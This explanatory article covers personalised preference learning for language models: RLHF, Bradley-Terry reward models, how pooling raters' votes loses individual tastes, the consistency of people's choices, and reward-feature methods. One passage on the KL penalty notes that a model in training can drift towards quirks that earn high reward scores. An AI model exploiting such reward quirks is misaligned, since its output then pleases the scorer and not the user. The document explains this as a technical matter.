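# Training AI on personal preferences and private tasks when each user supplies little data

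## What makes a task subjective, and how are models normally trained on preferences?

Personalised preference learning is the part of machine learning that tries to fit a system's outputs to what one person wants, whereas ordinary training fits them to what people want on the whole. The systems are mostly language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and write replies to users' requests, or prompts. For many prompts, fitting the reply to the individual hardly matters, but for some it determines whether the reply is useful.

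Two users, Ana and Tom, each ask for an email telling a brother that there will be no more loans. Ana wants four plain sentences, because her family treats a long explanation as an invitation to negotiate. Tom wants the same refusal in a warm, page-long email, because he and his brother only started speaking again last year. Each would be unhappy with the other's email, with good reason. Seeing how the brothers react would not settle which email is better, because Ana and Tom also have different ideas of what a good reaction would be.

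By contrast, if the request is for code that sorts a list of dates, a program can run the code on test cases and report whether it passes, and Ana and Tom would accept the same verdict. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls such tasks verifiable, meaning that the output can be measured against a definitive ground truth, and contrasts them with aesthetics and creativity. Developers like verifiable tasks because, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, a checking program takes very little compute and returns the same score every time. Flattery doesn't affect the score, as long as the tests capture the goal. *What Broke & Why* recommends making a task verifiable if at all possible, but concedes that open-ended helpfulness is mostly hard to verify.

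A task is subjective when informed people reasonably disagree about which output is better. Some tasks that no program can check are not subjective in this sense. A diagnosis from a written case history may have one right answer that no program can confirm, and nearly every reader may prefer a clear summary to a muddled one, even though no automatic test can tell them apart. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, arguing that where users all prefer the same output, ordinary training can already capture the preference and personalisation has nothing to add.

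Subjectivity also comes in degrees. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) describes a spectrum of questions, from what the capital of France is to whether abortion is wrong. Its 1,500 participants scored how much various qualities of a language model matter, from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with fairly little spread. People disagreed more about how much it matters that a model reflects the user's values, which averaged 54, with scores spread widely in both directions.

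People disagree within countries as well as between them when choosing among replies that reflect different values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, while others want a secular one. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, showing each person 20 everyday prompts with four possible replies to each. Two of the four were at opposite ends of a dimension of values, such as traditional versus secular. In all five countries, most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but a substantial share leaned clearly towards each extreme. This suggests that nationality is a poor guide to an individual user's preferences, though it does not show how often everyday replies divide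 people, because the researchers had picked the replies to differ.

### Disagreement, scarcity and privacy

The email to the brother is hard to train for, for three reasons that need different remedies. Ana and Tom disagree, and neither will give a system much feedback to learn from. The facts behind their choices (the old loans and last year's reconciliation) are also private, which limits what a company can collect and train on.

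These difficulties often occur together, but they don't have to. People disagree about films publicly and at length, so data on their preferences is plentiful. Assigning billing codes to hospital notes has agreed answers but requires private records. A speaker of a rare dialect may supply very few recordings to a speech recogniser, though nobody disputes what the words were. Easing one difficulty can also worsen another. For example, collecting more of Tom's emails would provide more data but make the privacy problem worse.

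### From comparisons to a score

When there is no right answer to check against, developers ask people which output they like better. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on training language models, gives "Which tone is kinder?" as a typical question. The standard way to train a model on such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe that later systems typically follow, which was used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The recipe starts with a model that has already learned to imitate good replies written by people.

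That model writes two or more outputs for the same prompt, and a rater, usually a paid contractor, picks the better one. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that judging is much easier than writing, so a rater who could not write a tactful refusal can still recognise one. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an output, but developers usually keep only which output was chosen and which was rejected. The chosen output was better than the alternative shown, but it may not be good. If Ana sees two rambling emails, her choice between them does not record that she wanted a short one. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used some 33,000 prompts for this stage. To save time, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs at once, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons.

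The next step builds a substitute for the raters. A reward model takes a prompt x and an output y and returns one number, r(x, y), a score for how much people will like the output. Raters never supply that number. Developers infer it from the choices, usually by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here y and y′ are two outputs for the same prompt, and σ is the logistic (or sigmoid) function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the short email scores 3 and the long one scores 2, the gap is 1, and the predicted chance that a rater picks the short email is σ(1), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, a gap of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, since only the gap enters the formula. A reward score is therefore meaningful only in comparison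 with the score of another output for the same prompt.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights to make the raters' choices as likely as possible. Each comparison adds a loss of −log σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen output's score minus the rejected one's. In the example, a rater who picks the short email adds 0.31 to the loss and one who picks the long email adds 1.31. Choices to which the model assigns a lower probability therefore change the weights more. If 73 of 100 raters pick the short email, the total loss is lowest when its score is almost exactly 1 higher than the long email's.

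In practice the reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) work through the simplest case in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book. The language model turns a prompt and an output into a long list of numerical features, φ(x, y), and the score is a weighted sum of those features. The weights come from ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the feature lists of the two outputs being compared. The regression fits one set of weights to all the raters' choices.

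To test how well reward models predict people's choices, Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by raters in the remaining group. The raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so by this measure the models predicted a rater's choices about as well as another rater would. But the raters were contractors who had all passed the same screening test, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the raters had not written the prompts and may have misread what the users who wrote them wanted.

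### Training the language model against the score

The last step trains the language model to write outputs that the reward model scores highly. The model writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Without a brake this goes wrong. The reward model is only an approximation, and the language model can drift towards whatever quirks happen to earn high scores. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model, and the training maximises

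average of r(x, y) − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training and π_ref the starting model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and τ sets the strength of the penalty.

The best π for this objective multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(r/τ), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, if the starting model is equally likely to write either of the two earlier emails, which have a gap of 1, then with τ = 1 the trained model writes the short email 73% of the time. With τ = 0.2, it writes the short email more than 99% of the time, even though a quarter of the raters did not prefer it.

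Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues derive it from the same objective and the same Bradley-Terry formula, so it also assumes that each response has one score for everybody. Recent systems combine preference training with checkable rewards. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model of that name, describes rule-based checkers for code, logic and instruction following. For tasks without a checker, a reward model compares each response with a fixed reference response, and the resulting Bradley-Terry win rate is the reward.

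Training on a single shared score can greatly improve a model. Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### Where the person drops out

Ana and Tom each compare the same two emails. With a label for the rater, their records are (x, short, long, Ana) and (x, long, short, Tom), with the chosen email first. As Dong and colleagues lay out, standard practice pools such records, by majority vote for instance, and drops the label. The two records then contradict each other, and the best fit is a gap of zero between the emails' rewards. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes the same result for one user who wants a formal reply and another who wants a casual one, where the shared reward rates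 both replies about equally and satisfies neither user. How much this matters depends on how often, and how sharply, people disagree.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the rater's identity "hidden context" that affects the choice but isn't given to the reward model. The omission is easy to miss because the formula fits the pooled votes whether or not raters share the same preference. A gap of 1 results if every rater leans towards the short email and picks it 73% of the time, or if 73% of raters always want the short email and 27% always want the long one. In the first case, the dissenting votes are slips and the short email suits everyone. In the second, a model that always writes the short email gives 27% of raters the wrong one every time.

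Standard RLHF in effect treats disagreement between raters as mistakes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) states the assumption that aggregating the raters' judgments recovers the true signal when they disagree. That is reasonable if a tired rater missed an error in a summary, but much less so for the disagreement between Ana and Tom.

Whether researchers can undo the pooling later depends on which rater data the dataset includes. HH, a widely used collection of 169,352 comparisons, does not identify which of its 115 raters made each one. Nvidia first released HelpSteer2 with only the mean scores of five raters, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that a later update added the individual scores. Kirk and colleagues tied every rating in PRISM to a pseudonymous rater ID from the start.

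The repair is easy to write down. Let the reward depend on the person u as well as on the prompt and the output:

P(u prefers y to y′) = σ(r(x, y, u) − r(x, y′, u))

Now the gap can be 2 for Ana and −2 for Tom, so she has an 88% chance of choosing the short email and he has a 12% chance, without contradiction. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends this change to the language model, giving each user a version that maximises r(x, y, u). In practice, the versions can share most of their weights, or they can be a single model that receives different information about each user in the prompt.

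The input u is needed because people leave most of this context out of their requests. Some of it is private, and some is taste that they would struggle to put into words. If Tom did mention the reconciliation in his request, his x would differ from Ana's, and an ordinary r(x, y) could in principle tell them apart.

### Too little data per person

Each user supplies little evidence for r(x, y, u). Forty contractors can all contribute to r(x, y), but only Tom's own choices bear directly on r(x, y, Tom). Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors vote between answers from two models. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) found that 115 of the 13,383 users in one released Arena dataset, under 1%, had cast 25 votes or more. Paid participants give more, though still not much. Zhang and colleagues found that the median participant made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in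 Community Alignment, their own dataset, which they designed partly for research on personalisation.

A new user has supplied no data, and the problem of serving such a user is called cold start. Dong and colleagues tested how well various methods adapt to new users, using 30, 100 or 300 comparisons per person. Even 30 is more than the typical PRISM participant supplied.

These problems first arose in recommender systems, the software that picks films or videos for each user of Netflix or TikTok. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists cold start among that field's characteristic difficulties, along with preference drift, the change in a person's tastes over time. One of the field's main solutions to sparse data was to use other people's ratings. Most users have rated only a few films, but their selections overlap, so a system can find users whose ratings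 match Tom's so far and use their ratings of a new film to guess his. Xie and colleagues suggest the same approach for language models, since a group of people with similar preferences may supply enough feedback where one member does not.

Recommender systems are only a partial precedent. They rank items that already exist, as Guan and colleagues observe, and thousands of people may rate the same film. A language model writes a new text each time, and perhaps nobody but Tom and the brother will ever read that email. This overlap is also missing from HH and PRISM, where each prompt went to a single rater. Zhang and colleagues present Community Alignment as the first general preference dataset in which raters overlap, with ten or more people rating each of 2,582 prompts. A method that uses other users' data therefore usually has to match people by qualities of what they chose, such as length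 or warmth, rather than by items they both liked.

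## When is it worth modelling the individual, and how much data does that take?

Modelling the individual is worthwhile when preferences differ between users but stay fairly stable for each user over time. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a subjective question to which 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% prefer another. A system that cannot tell users apart can either always give the majority's reply, which leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, or give each reply in proportion to the share of people who prefer it, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

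Barreto and colleagues turn this into a guessing game. A player picks one of two replies, y or y′, and scores a point if a randomly drawn user prefers it. Let z be the probability that a particular user prefers y, and let E stand for the average over users. A player who must pick before meeting the user should go with the average preference, which earns max(E[z], 1 − E[z]) points a round. A player who meets the user first can pick that user's likelier favourite, which earns E[max(z, 1 − z)]. Meeting the user first is never worse:

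E[max(z, 1 − z)] ≥ max(E[z], 1 − E[z])

People are not perfectly predictable, so suppose that 51% of users prefer the short email with probability 0.8 and the other 49% prefer it with probability 0.2. Then E[z] is 0.51 × 0.8 + 0.49 × 0.2, or 0.506. The best single choice pleases users 50.6% of the time, and a personalised choice pleases them 80% of the time. Personalisation cannot reduce the remaining 20%, because it comes from users departing from their own usual preference.

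The two sides of the inequality are equal when everyone leans the same way. If half the users prefer the short email with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.6, both players pick it every time and score 75%. The gain comes only from users who prefer the less popular option more than half the time, however strongly the others lean. In the earlier example, where the short email got 73% of the votes, personalisation would gain nothing if the other votes were mistakes, and 27 percentage points if they came from people who always want the long one.

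Pooling users' preferences loses more when replies differ in several ways at once. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, describes a hypothetical case in which 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer nuanced caveats, and notes that one user can be in the minority on formality, level of detail and style together. If 60% of users were in the majority on each of these three qualities, independently of the others, only about 22% (0.6³) would be in the majority on all three.

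### What pooled training computes

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of voting theory applied to language models, shows that pooled training behaves like an election method called the Borda rule rather than simply following the majority. A reply's Borda score is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Given unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each reply any score, Bradley-Terry training ranks replies exactly by their Borda scores.

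If a reply's predicted win rate against random rivals differed from its actual win rate, raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. So at the best fit, the two rates match for every reply. Because the predicted win rate always rises with the score, ranking replies by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate. Real reward models only approximate this, because they see few comparisons and have to generalise across prompts.

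Suppose we add a third email, and 51% of users rank the three short, medium, long, while the other 49% rank them medium, long, short. The medium email beats the short one in 49% of comparisons and the long one in all of them, for an average of 74.5%. The short email averages 51% and the long one 24.5%. Pooled training therefore scores the medium email highest, although 51% of users prefer the short one. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability, and the classic objection is that it rewards bland replies over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

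Many developers first reduce the raters' votes on each pair to a majority verdict. Halpern and colleagues explain that this changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks replies by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. Because of this data-cleaning step, the short email now comes top, with two wins, and 49% of users get the email they like least.

The Borda ranking also depends on which alternatives are present. Without the long email, which is nobody's favourite, the short one beats the medium one by 51 to 49. Language models make this sensitivity worse because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues warn that the number of near-duplicates can shift the learned scores.

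Kenneth Arrow's 1950 impossibility theorem shows that, with at least three options, no method of combining people's rankings can always produce a consistent group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, avoid making one voter a dictator and keep the ranking of two options independent of a third. Gârbacea cites the theorem against pooling preferences, but only as conceptual motivation. Its formal conditions don't transfer directly to RLHF, which fits continuous scores to probabilistic choices rather than combining rankings of discrete options. Still, any way of pooling conflicting preferences involves a value judgement. The theorem doesn't measure how much users lose from pooling. It also concerns decisions that a group must make together, and Ana and Tom don't need to agree on an email. Gârbacea wants to keep a common standard for rules that should bind everyone, such as safety limits.

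Gârbacea also argues that personalisation helps users with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off. That is true in the guessing game, where the player knows each user's z. A real system has to estimate z, and a poor estimate can make its replies worse than the shared ones.

### Room for personalisation

Dong and colleagues use "room for personalization" to mean the most that personalisation could add, which is the gap between how consistently a user makes choices and how well a shared model predicts them. This gap shrinks when people agree with one another, because the shared model is already good, and when they contradict themselves, because even a perfect model of the individual is often wrong.

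Dong and colleagues measured three datasets, using a majority vote to represent the shared model. P-SOUPS contains simulated users with opposite tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. TL;DR contains the five busiest human raters' choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Personal-LLM uses eight reward models in place of users.

| Dataset | Simulated or real users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% of users dissent | How often the majority vote matches each user | Users' consistency |
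|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% | perfect by design |
| TL;DR | 5 real | 49% | 27% | 81–87% | unknown |
| Personal-LLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% | perfect by design |

On P-SOUPS, personalisation could improve on the majority vote by 41 to 49 points, because users never contradict themselves and the majority vote does little better than a coin flip. On TL;DR, the possible gain would be only 13 to 19 points even if raters were perfectly consistent. Dong and colleagues doubt that people are more than 90% consistent, and at 90% the gain would shrink to between 3 and 9 points. In Personal-LLM, most disagreements involve only one or two dissenters out of eight, but the majority vote is wrong about one particular user two-thirds of the time, so an average over users would hide most of what personalisation could do for that user.

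In the experiments, personalisation helped more where there was more room for it. It helped most on P-SOUPS, while on TL;DR nearly every method performed about as well as the shared model. However, the experiments covered only three datasets, and P-SOUPS users disagree about everything by design.

Disagreement among real people varies by subject. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.50 for law, 0.48 for science and technology, 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. The order is what one would expect, but the differences are modest. These figures also don't show whether the experts had different tastes or were each unsure, which could only be learned by asking the same person to judge the same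 pair twice.

### How often people repeat their own choices

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides the most direct evidence of how consistent a person's preferences are. Participants compared pairs of AI replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They chose the same reply again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, so the 68% figure has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The researchers had also selected pairs with substantial differences, so choices between more similar replies may be less consistent.

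If a person's repeat rate is 68%, the best possible system would predict between 68% and 80% of their choices, leaving aside repeat judgements of "about the same". Someone who picks the short email 80% of the time will make the same choice twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2², which is 68%, and a system that always predicted the short email would be right 80% of the time. Someone who has firm views on 36% of pairs and chooses at random on the rest would have the same repeat rate, but no system could predict more than 68% of their choices.

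Repeat rates also help separate taste from noise. In the earlier example, with users split 51 to 49, two randomly chosen users agree 50% of the time, and the same user asked twice gives the same answer 68% of the time. For any pair of replies, the difference between these rates is twice the variance of z across users. If the rates were equal, all the disagreement would be noise and there would be nothing to personalise. Few datasets allow this check. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, 2025) reviewed language-processing research and found that studies rarely report how consistently people agree with themselves. In its new experiments on four language tasks, people answered inconsistently about 25% of the time.

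People seem to be least consistent on the questions where personalisation looks most attractive. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes a study that repeatedly gave 52 people the same moral scenarios. Most gave the same answer more than 90% of the time overall, but only five never changed an answer. Participants were less consistent on controversial scenarios than on uncontroversial ones, and their individual consistency on the controversial ones ranged from 50%, no better than chance, to 100%.

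Recommender systems met this limit earlier. Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, asked people to rate the same film trailers several times, and only 35% of users were constant in their ratings. The best possible recommender predicts each user's average rating for an item, and its typical error is still

√(average of σ²)

where σ² is the variance of one user's repeated ratings of one item. Researchers call this floor the magic barrier. When Jasberg and Sizov compared three hypothetical recommenders on successive rounds of ratings, the order of the three changed from round to round. Near the barrier, one system can beat another by luck, and a developer may mistake a lucky round for progress.

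Some inconsistent answers may have no preference behind them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* compares scores that the same PRISM participant gave to near-identical exchanges. In 19.9% of 683 pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The paper calls such ratings non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no opinion but have to enter a number. It classifies 25 of 44 conflicting ratings of identical exchanges this way. Another 14 look like constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

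These cases need different remedies. A system has nothing to learn from the ratings of the greeting, while the Kanye West ratings may carry some information about what the person cares about. The paper reports that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks, so inattention may not fully explain them. The errors also do not always cancel out. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harmfulness ratings, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, so a model fitted to one of those raters could overestimate that person's tolerance for harm.

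Personal tastes can differ in stable ways even when people's individual ratings are inconsistent. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, listeners' repeated ratings correlated at only 0.49 on average, yet private taste accounted for between 59% and 75% of the stable variation, and shared taste for the rest. Combining many answers also gives a more stable measure. Participants in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) repeated a personality questionnaire after two weeks and gave the same answer to just 58% of the items, but their trait scores, which each combine several items, correlated at 0.88 between the two sessions.

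Stable tastes may still be hard to generalise from. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) breaks down the variation in survey answers that people gave on two occasions, after removing the average answer to each question. Stable differences between people made up 61% of the remaining variation. Of those 61 points, only 6 came from a general tendency to answer higher or lower across questions, and 55 were specific to the combination of person and question. If preferences about AI replies work the same way, learning that Tom likes long emails to his brother may reveal little about how he wants a recipe written, and a few examples from each user would cover only a small part of what makes that user different.

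### What it costs to learn one person's preference

How many choices a system needs from a user before it can improve on the shared reply depends on how good that reply already is. Suppose each user favours one of two email lengths and picks it 80% of the time, and a simple system gives each user the length they have picked more often so far. After one choice, the system has the right length for 80% of users and the wrong one for 20%, so its next email pleases users 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of the time. This rises to 73.8% after three choices, 76.5% after five and 78% after seven.

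When users are split 51 to 49, a shared reply pleases them 50.6% of the time, and a system that personalises from a single choice per user does better. If 95% of users lean towards the short email, the shared reply pleases them 77% of the time. The simple system then needs seven choices per user to overtake it, and with fewer, personalisation makes the service worse. A more careful system would start from what most people want and depart from it only on strong evidence, which would avoid most of the early loss. Its eventual gain would still be small, from 77% to at most 80%.

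In this example, seven choices are enough to establish Tom's preference about one quality. Real replies differ in many qualities, and a system needs data from other raters to learn which ones matter to people before it can estimate how much they matter to Tom.

### More raters or more comparisons from each

Barreto and colleagues analyse how to spend a fixed budget of comparisons on that shared data. They suppose that a developer draws m raters at random and gets n comparisons from each, then measures a model's average loss on the results. The developer wants that figure to be close to the model's true loss over all users, including people who supplied no training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the two is no larger than

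(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

W is the variation within a person, meaning how much the model's loss changes from one of that person's comparisons to the next, averaged over people. B is the variation between people, or how much the average loss differs from one person to another. A model that predicts Ana well and Tom badly has a large B. For large m, the leading term of the bound is proportional to

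√((W/n + B)/m)

The number of comparisons per rater, n, divides only W, while the number of raters, m, divides both W and B. With a budget of 1,000 comparisons, W = 0.1 and B = 0.05, the leading term is proportional to √(0.15/1,000), or about 0.012, if 1,000 raters give one comparison each. If 10 raters give 100 each, it is proportional to √(0.051/10), or about 0.071, nearly six times larger. With the smaller terms included and δ = 0.05, the full bound is 0.035 in the first case and 0.35 in the second, on a loss scale from 0 to 1.

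Asking the ten raters more questions barely helps. Even with infinitely many comparisons from each, the leading term only falls from 0.0714 to 0.0707. The developer would know exactly what those ten people like, but they may be an unusual sample, and asking them more questions cannot correct for that. On these figures, it takes at least 334 raters to do as well as 1,000 raters who answer once, however many comparisons each of the 334 makes.

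For a fixed budget, the bound is smallest when every comparison comes from a new rater. Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impractical, and a developer of a personalised system should not follow it literally. The bound measures how far to trust a given model's training loss, but a personalised system also has to learn which qualities people weigh differently, and for that it needs several choices from the same person. With one choice from each of 1,000 strangers, it cannot tell whether people disagree or are all unsure. It is therefore sensible to recruit widely and ask each rater for only enough comparisons to show a pattern.

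A second bound covers the usual case, where the developer picks the model that fits the training data best. The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of meaningfully different models to choose from. A family of personalised models contains every shared model and many more. If all users agree, the extra models cannot improve on the best shared one, and the developer will generally need more data to reach the same accuracy. The added data may be justified when users disagree, because the best personalised model can then be much better than the best shared one.

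Barreto and colleagues checked these predictions with simulated users. Each user liked or disliked each of 13 measurable qualities of a reply, such as its length or number of adverbs, which allows 8,192 combinations of tastes. The researchers relabelled about 61,000 comparisons with these users' choices and tested the models on 500 users who had supplied no training data. The personalised model improved with more training raters. As tastes became more varied, the shared model's accuracy fell, while the personalised model's hardly changed once it could learn 32 or more qualities. However, the simulated users always chose the reply that better fitted their tastes, so the test left out the inconsistency of real people.

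### Raters who differ in the right ways

Having many raters will not help if they all differ in the same way. Suppose Ana wants short, plain emails, Tom wants long, warm ones, and every other rater resembles one of them. A system trained on their choices could not work out how much length and warmth each contribute, because the raters who want longer emails are always the ones who want warmer emails. It might then fail Mia, who wants a short, warm email.

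Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, turns this idea into a theorem. Kang was responding to conflicting experiments, some of which found that personalised methods beat shared ones while others found no benefit. The theorem assumes the structure that Barreto and colleagues also use, in which a user's reward is a weighted sum of shared reward features:

r(x, y, u) = λ_u · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) lists the features of reply y to prompt x, and λ_u lists the weight user u gives each one. Kang's condition, called decision-relevant user diversity, requires the users' weights to span every direction in feature space that could change which reply is best for someone.

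A stronger condition is easier to check. Multiply each user's weights by themselves to form a square matrix, and average over users:

G = E[λ_u λ_uᵀ]

The diversity condition holds if G has full rank, meaning that every direction in the feature space matters to at least one user. With length and warmth as the two features, Ana's weights are (−1, −1) and Tom's are (1, 1). Both give a matrix in which every entry is 1, so G has determinant 0 and covers only one direction, however many users with these weights a developer recruits. Adding users like Mia, whose weights are (−1, 1), so that all three types are equally common raises the determinant to 8/9, and G then covers both directions. In general, full rank requires at least as many distinct users as features.

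Kang measures success by regret, the reward a user misses when the system's top-ranked reply is not that user's best. When the condition holds, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. A "greedy" learner achieves this by refitting its model after each choice and favouring the replies that currently score highest, without deliberate experimentation. For training on a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed to bring expected regret below ε grows only as log(1/ε), so each halving of the regret requires the same number of extra comparisons. When the condition fails, total regret for every learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as log T over T rounds, and mistakes become rarer but never stop.

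These results depend on strong assumptions. Kang assumes a finite set of users whose weights never change and whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model or its extension to longer lists. The true reward model must belong to a bounded, closed family of candidates. For every user and prompt, one reply must also beat all others by at least a fixed margin. Kang defends the margin by arguing that people choose unreliably between nearly equal replies anyway, which fits the 58.6% repeat rate for "slightly better" choices. But the margin excludes the close calls that a real system is likely to get wrong.

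These assumptions may even account for what Kang attributes to diversity. The result for fixed datasets relies on them without the diversity condition. Read strictly, they also seem to rule out the failure that the log T result describes. If two candidate models in such a family gave nearly the same scores for every user, the fixed margin would make them recommend the same replies, so confusing the two would not make the recommendations worse. The diversity condition is therefore more useful as advice about whom to recruit than as a pass-or-fail test of a dataset.

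Kang's simulation illustrates the favourable case. It has 10 users and 10 features, with 100 prompts and 100 possible replies for each user, and the users' weights satisfy the diversity condition. In each round, the learner showed one user two replies, recorded the choice and updated its model. In all three runs, which differed in how strongly the learner favoured high-scoring replies, most of the regret came early, and the total had clearly levelled off within 200,000 rounds. That is about 20,000 comparisons per user, whereas the median PRISM participant supplied 19.

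## How can a system learn a new user's preferences from a few examples?

Most methods split the problem into a shared part and a personal part. The system learns from many raters which qualities of a reply people care about, then learns from a new user only how much that user cares about each quality. The shared part may take a large model and tens of thousands of comparisons, but the personal part can be a short list of numbers, which a few dozen comparisons may be enough to estimate.

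Such a system has to generalise to people who supplied none of its training data. Barreto and colleagues call this inter-user generalisation, and distinguish it from intra-user generalisation, which is predicting new choices by the raters who supplied the training data. Only inter-user generalisation helps with cold start, and some methods that do well on their own raters fail on new users.

The simplest version makes the reward a weighted sum:

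r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

This is the structure in Kang's theorem, with the user weights written as w_u instead of λ_u. Suppose the reward features φ(x, y) are brevity and formality. For a user with weights (2, −1), each unit of brevity adds two points of reward and each unit of formality takes one away. In the Bradley-Terry formula, only the difference between the two replies' features matters:

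P(u prefers y to y′) = σ(w_u · [φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)])

### Learning the features and the weights together

Barreto and colleagues' reward-feature model learns its features from raters' choices, without anyone specifying them. It starts from Gemma, a small open language model from Google, and replaces the last layer with one that outputs several numbers, which are the features of the reply. Each rater has a weight for every feature. Training adjusts the network and all the raters' weights together to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. The data are the same as in ordinary RLHF, plus an anonymous ID for the rater who made each choice, and raters never have to explain their choices.

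The reward-feature model learns from disagreement between users. A shared score could not fit both Ana's choice of the short email and Tom's choice of the long one. The reward-feature model can fit both by keeping a feature that distinguishes the two emails and giving it a positive weight for Ana and a negative weight for Tom.

Barreto and colleagues tested whether the rater IDs were necessary. They took a shared reward model trained without IDs and fitted new last-layer weights for each new user. With ten comparisons per user, this did no better than the unmodified shared model. Given the same ten comparisons, the reward-feature model predicted around 70% of choices. A developer therefore can't rely on adding personal weights to an existing reward model, because training on pooled votes may already have discarded the distinctions that matter.

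The number of features also matters. A model with too few can't express how the raters differ, while one with too many can turn into a separate reward model for each rater, leaving nothing shared to apply to a new user.

The learned features need not be qualities that a person would name. Suppose a model replaces brevity (b) and formality (f) with their sum and their difference. For a user with weights (1.25, −0.75) on the original features, weights (0.25, 1) on the new ones give the same rewards, since 0.25(b + f) + 1(b − f) = 1.25b − 0.75f. Both versions therefore fit the user's choices equally well, and names such as "brevity" are an interpretation that someone adds afterwards.

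Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) explain in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that this ambiguity makes training unstable. Because the unknown weights multiply the unknown features, training can get stuck in many poor solutions, depending on its random starting values. To find better starting values, their method, PReF, arranges the choices in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of replies. It then applies singular value decomposition, a standard technique that finds the few patterns accounting for most of the variation in a table. Those patterns become the initial features, and each rater's strength on each pattern becomes an initial weight. Ordinary training then refines both.

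PReF also penalises large user weights. Doubling every weight and halving every feature leaves the predictions unchanged, so without a penalty either the weights or the features can become very large. When Shenfeld and colleagues removed either the penalty or the informed start, results varied more between training runs.

The table is useful only if several people have judged the same pairs. PRISM lacks that overlap, so each column would hold a single entry. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used language models to simulate participants, which gave them 50 judgements per prompt. Their results on PRISM depend heavily on how well those models imitate people.

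### Fitting one new user

Once training ends, the developer freezes φ. A new user's comparisons then change only w_u, and fitting w_u is logistic regression, the same calculation that fits an ordinary linear reward model. This problem is convex, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor local optimum.

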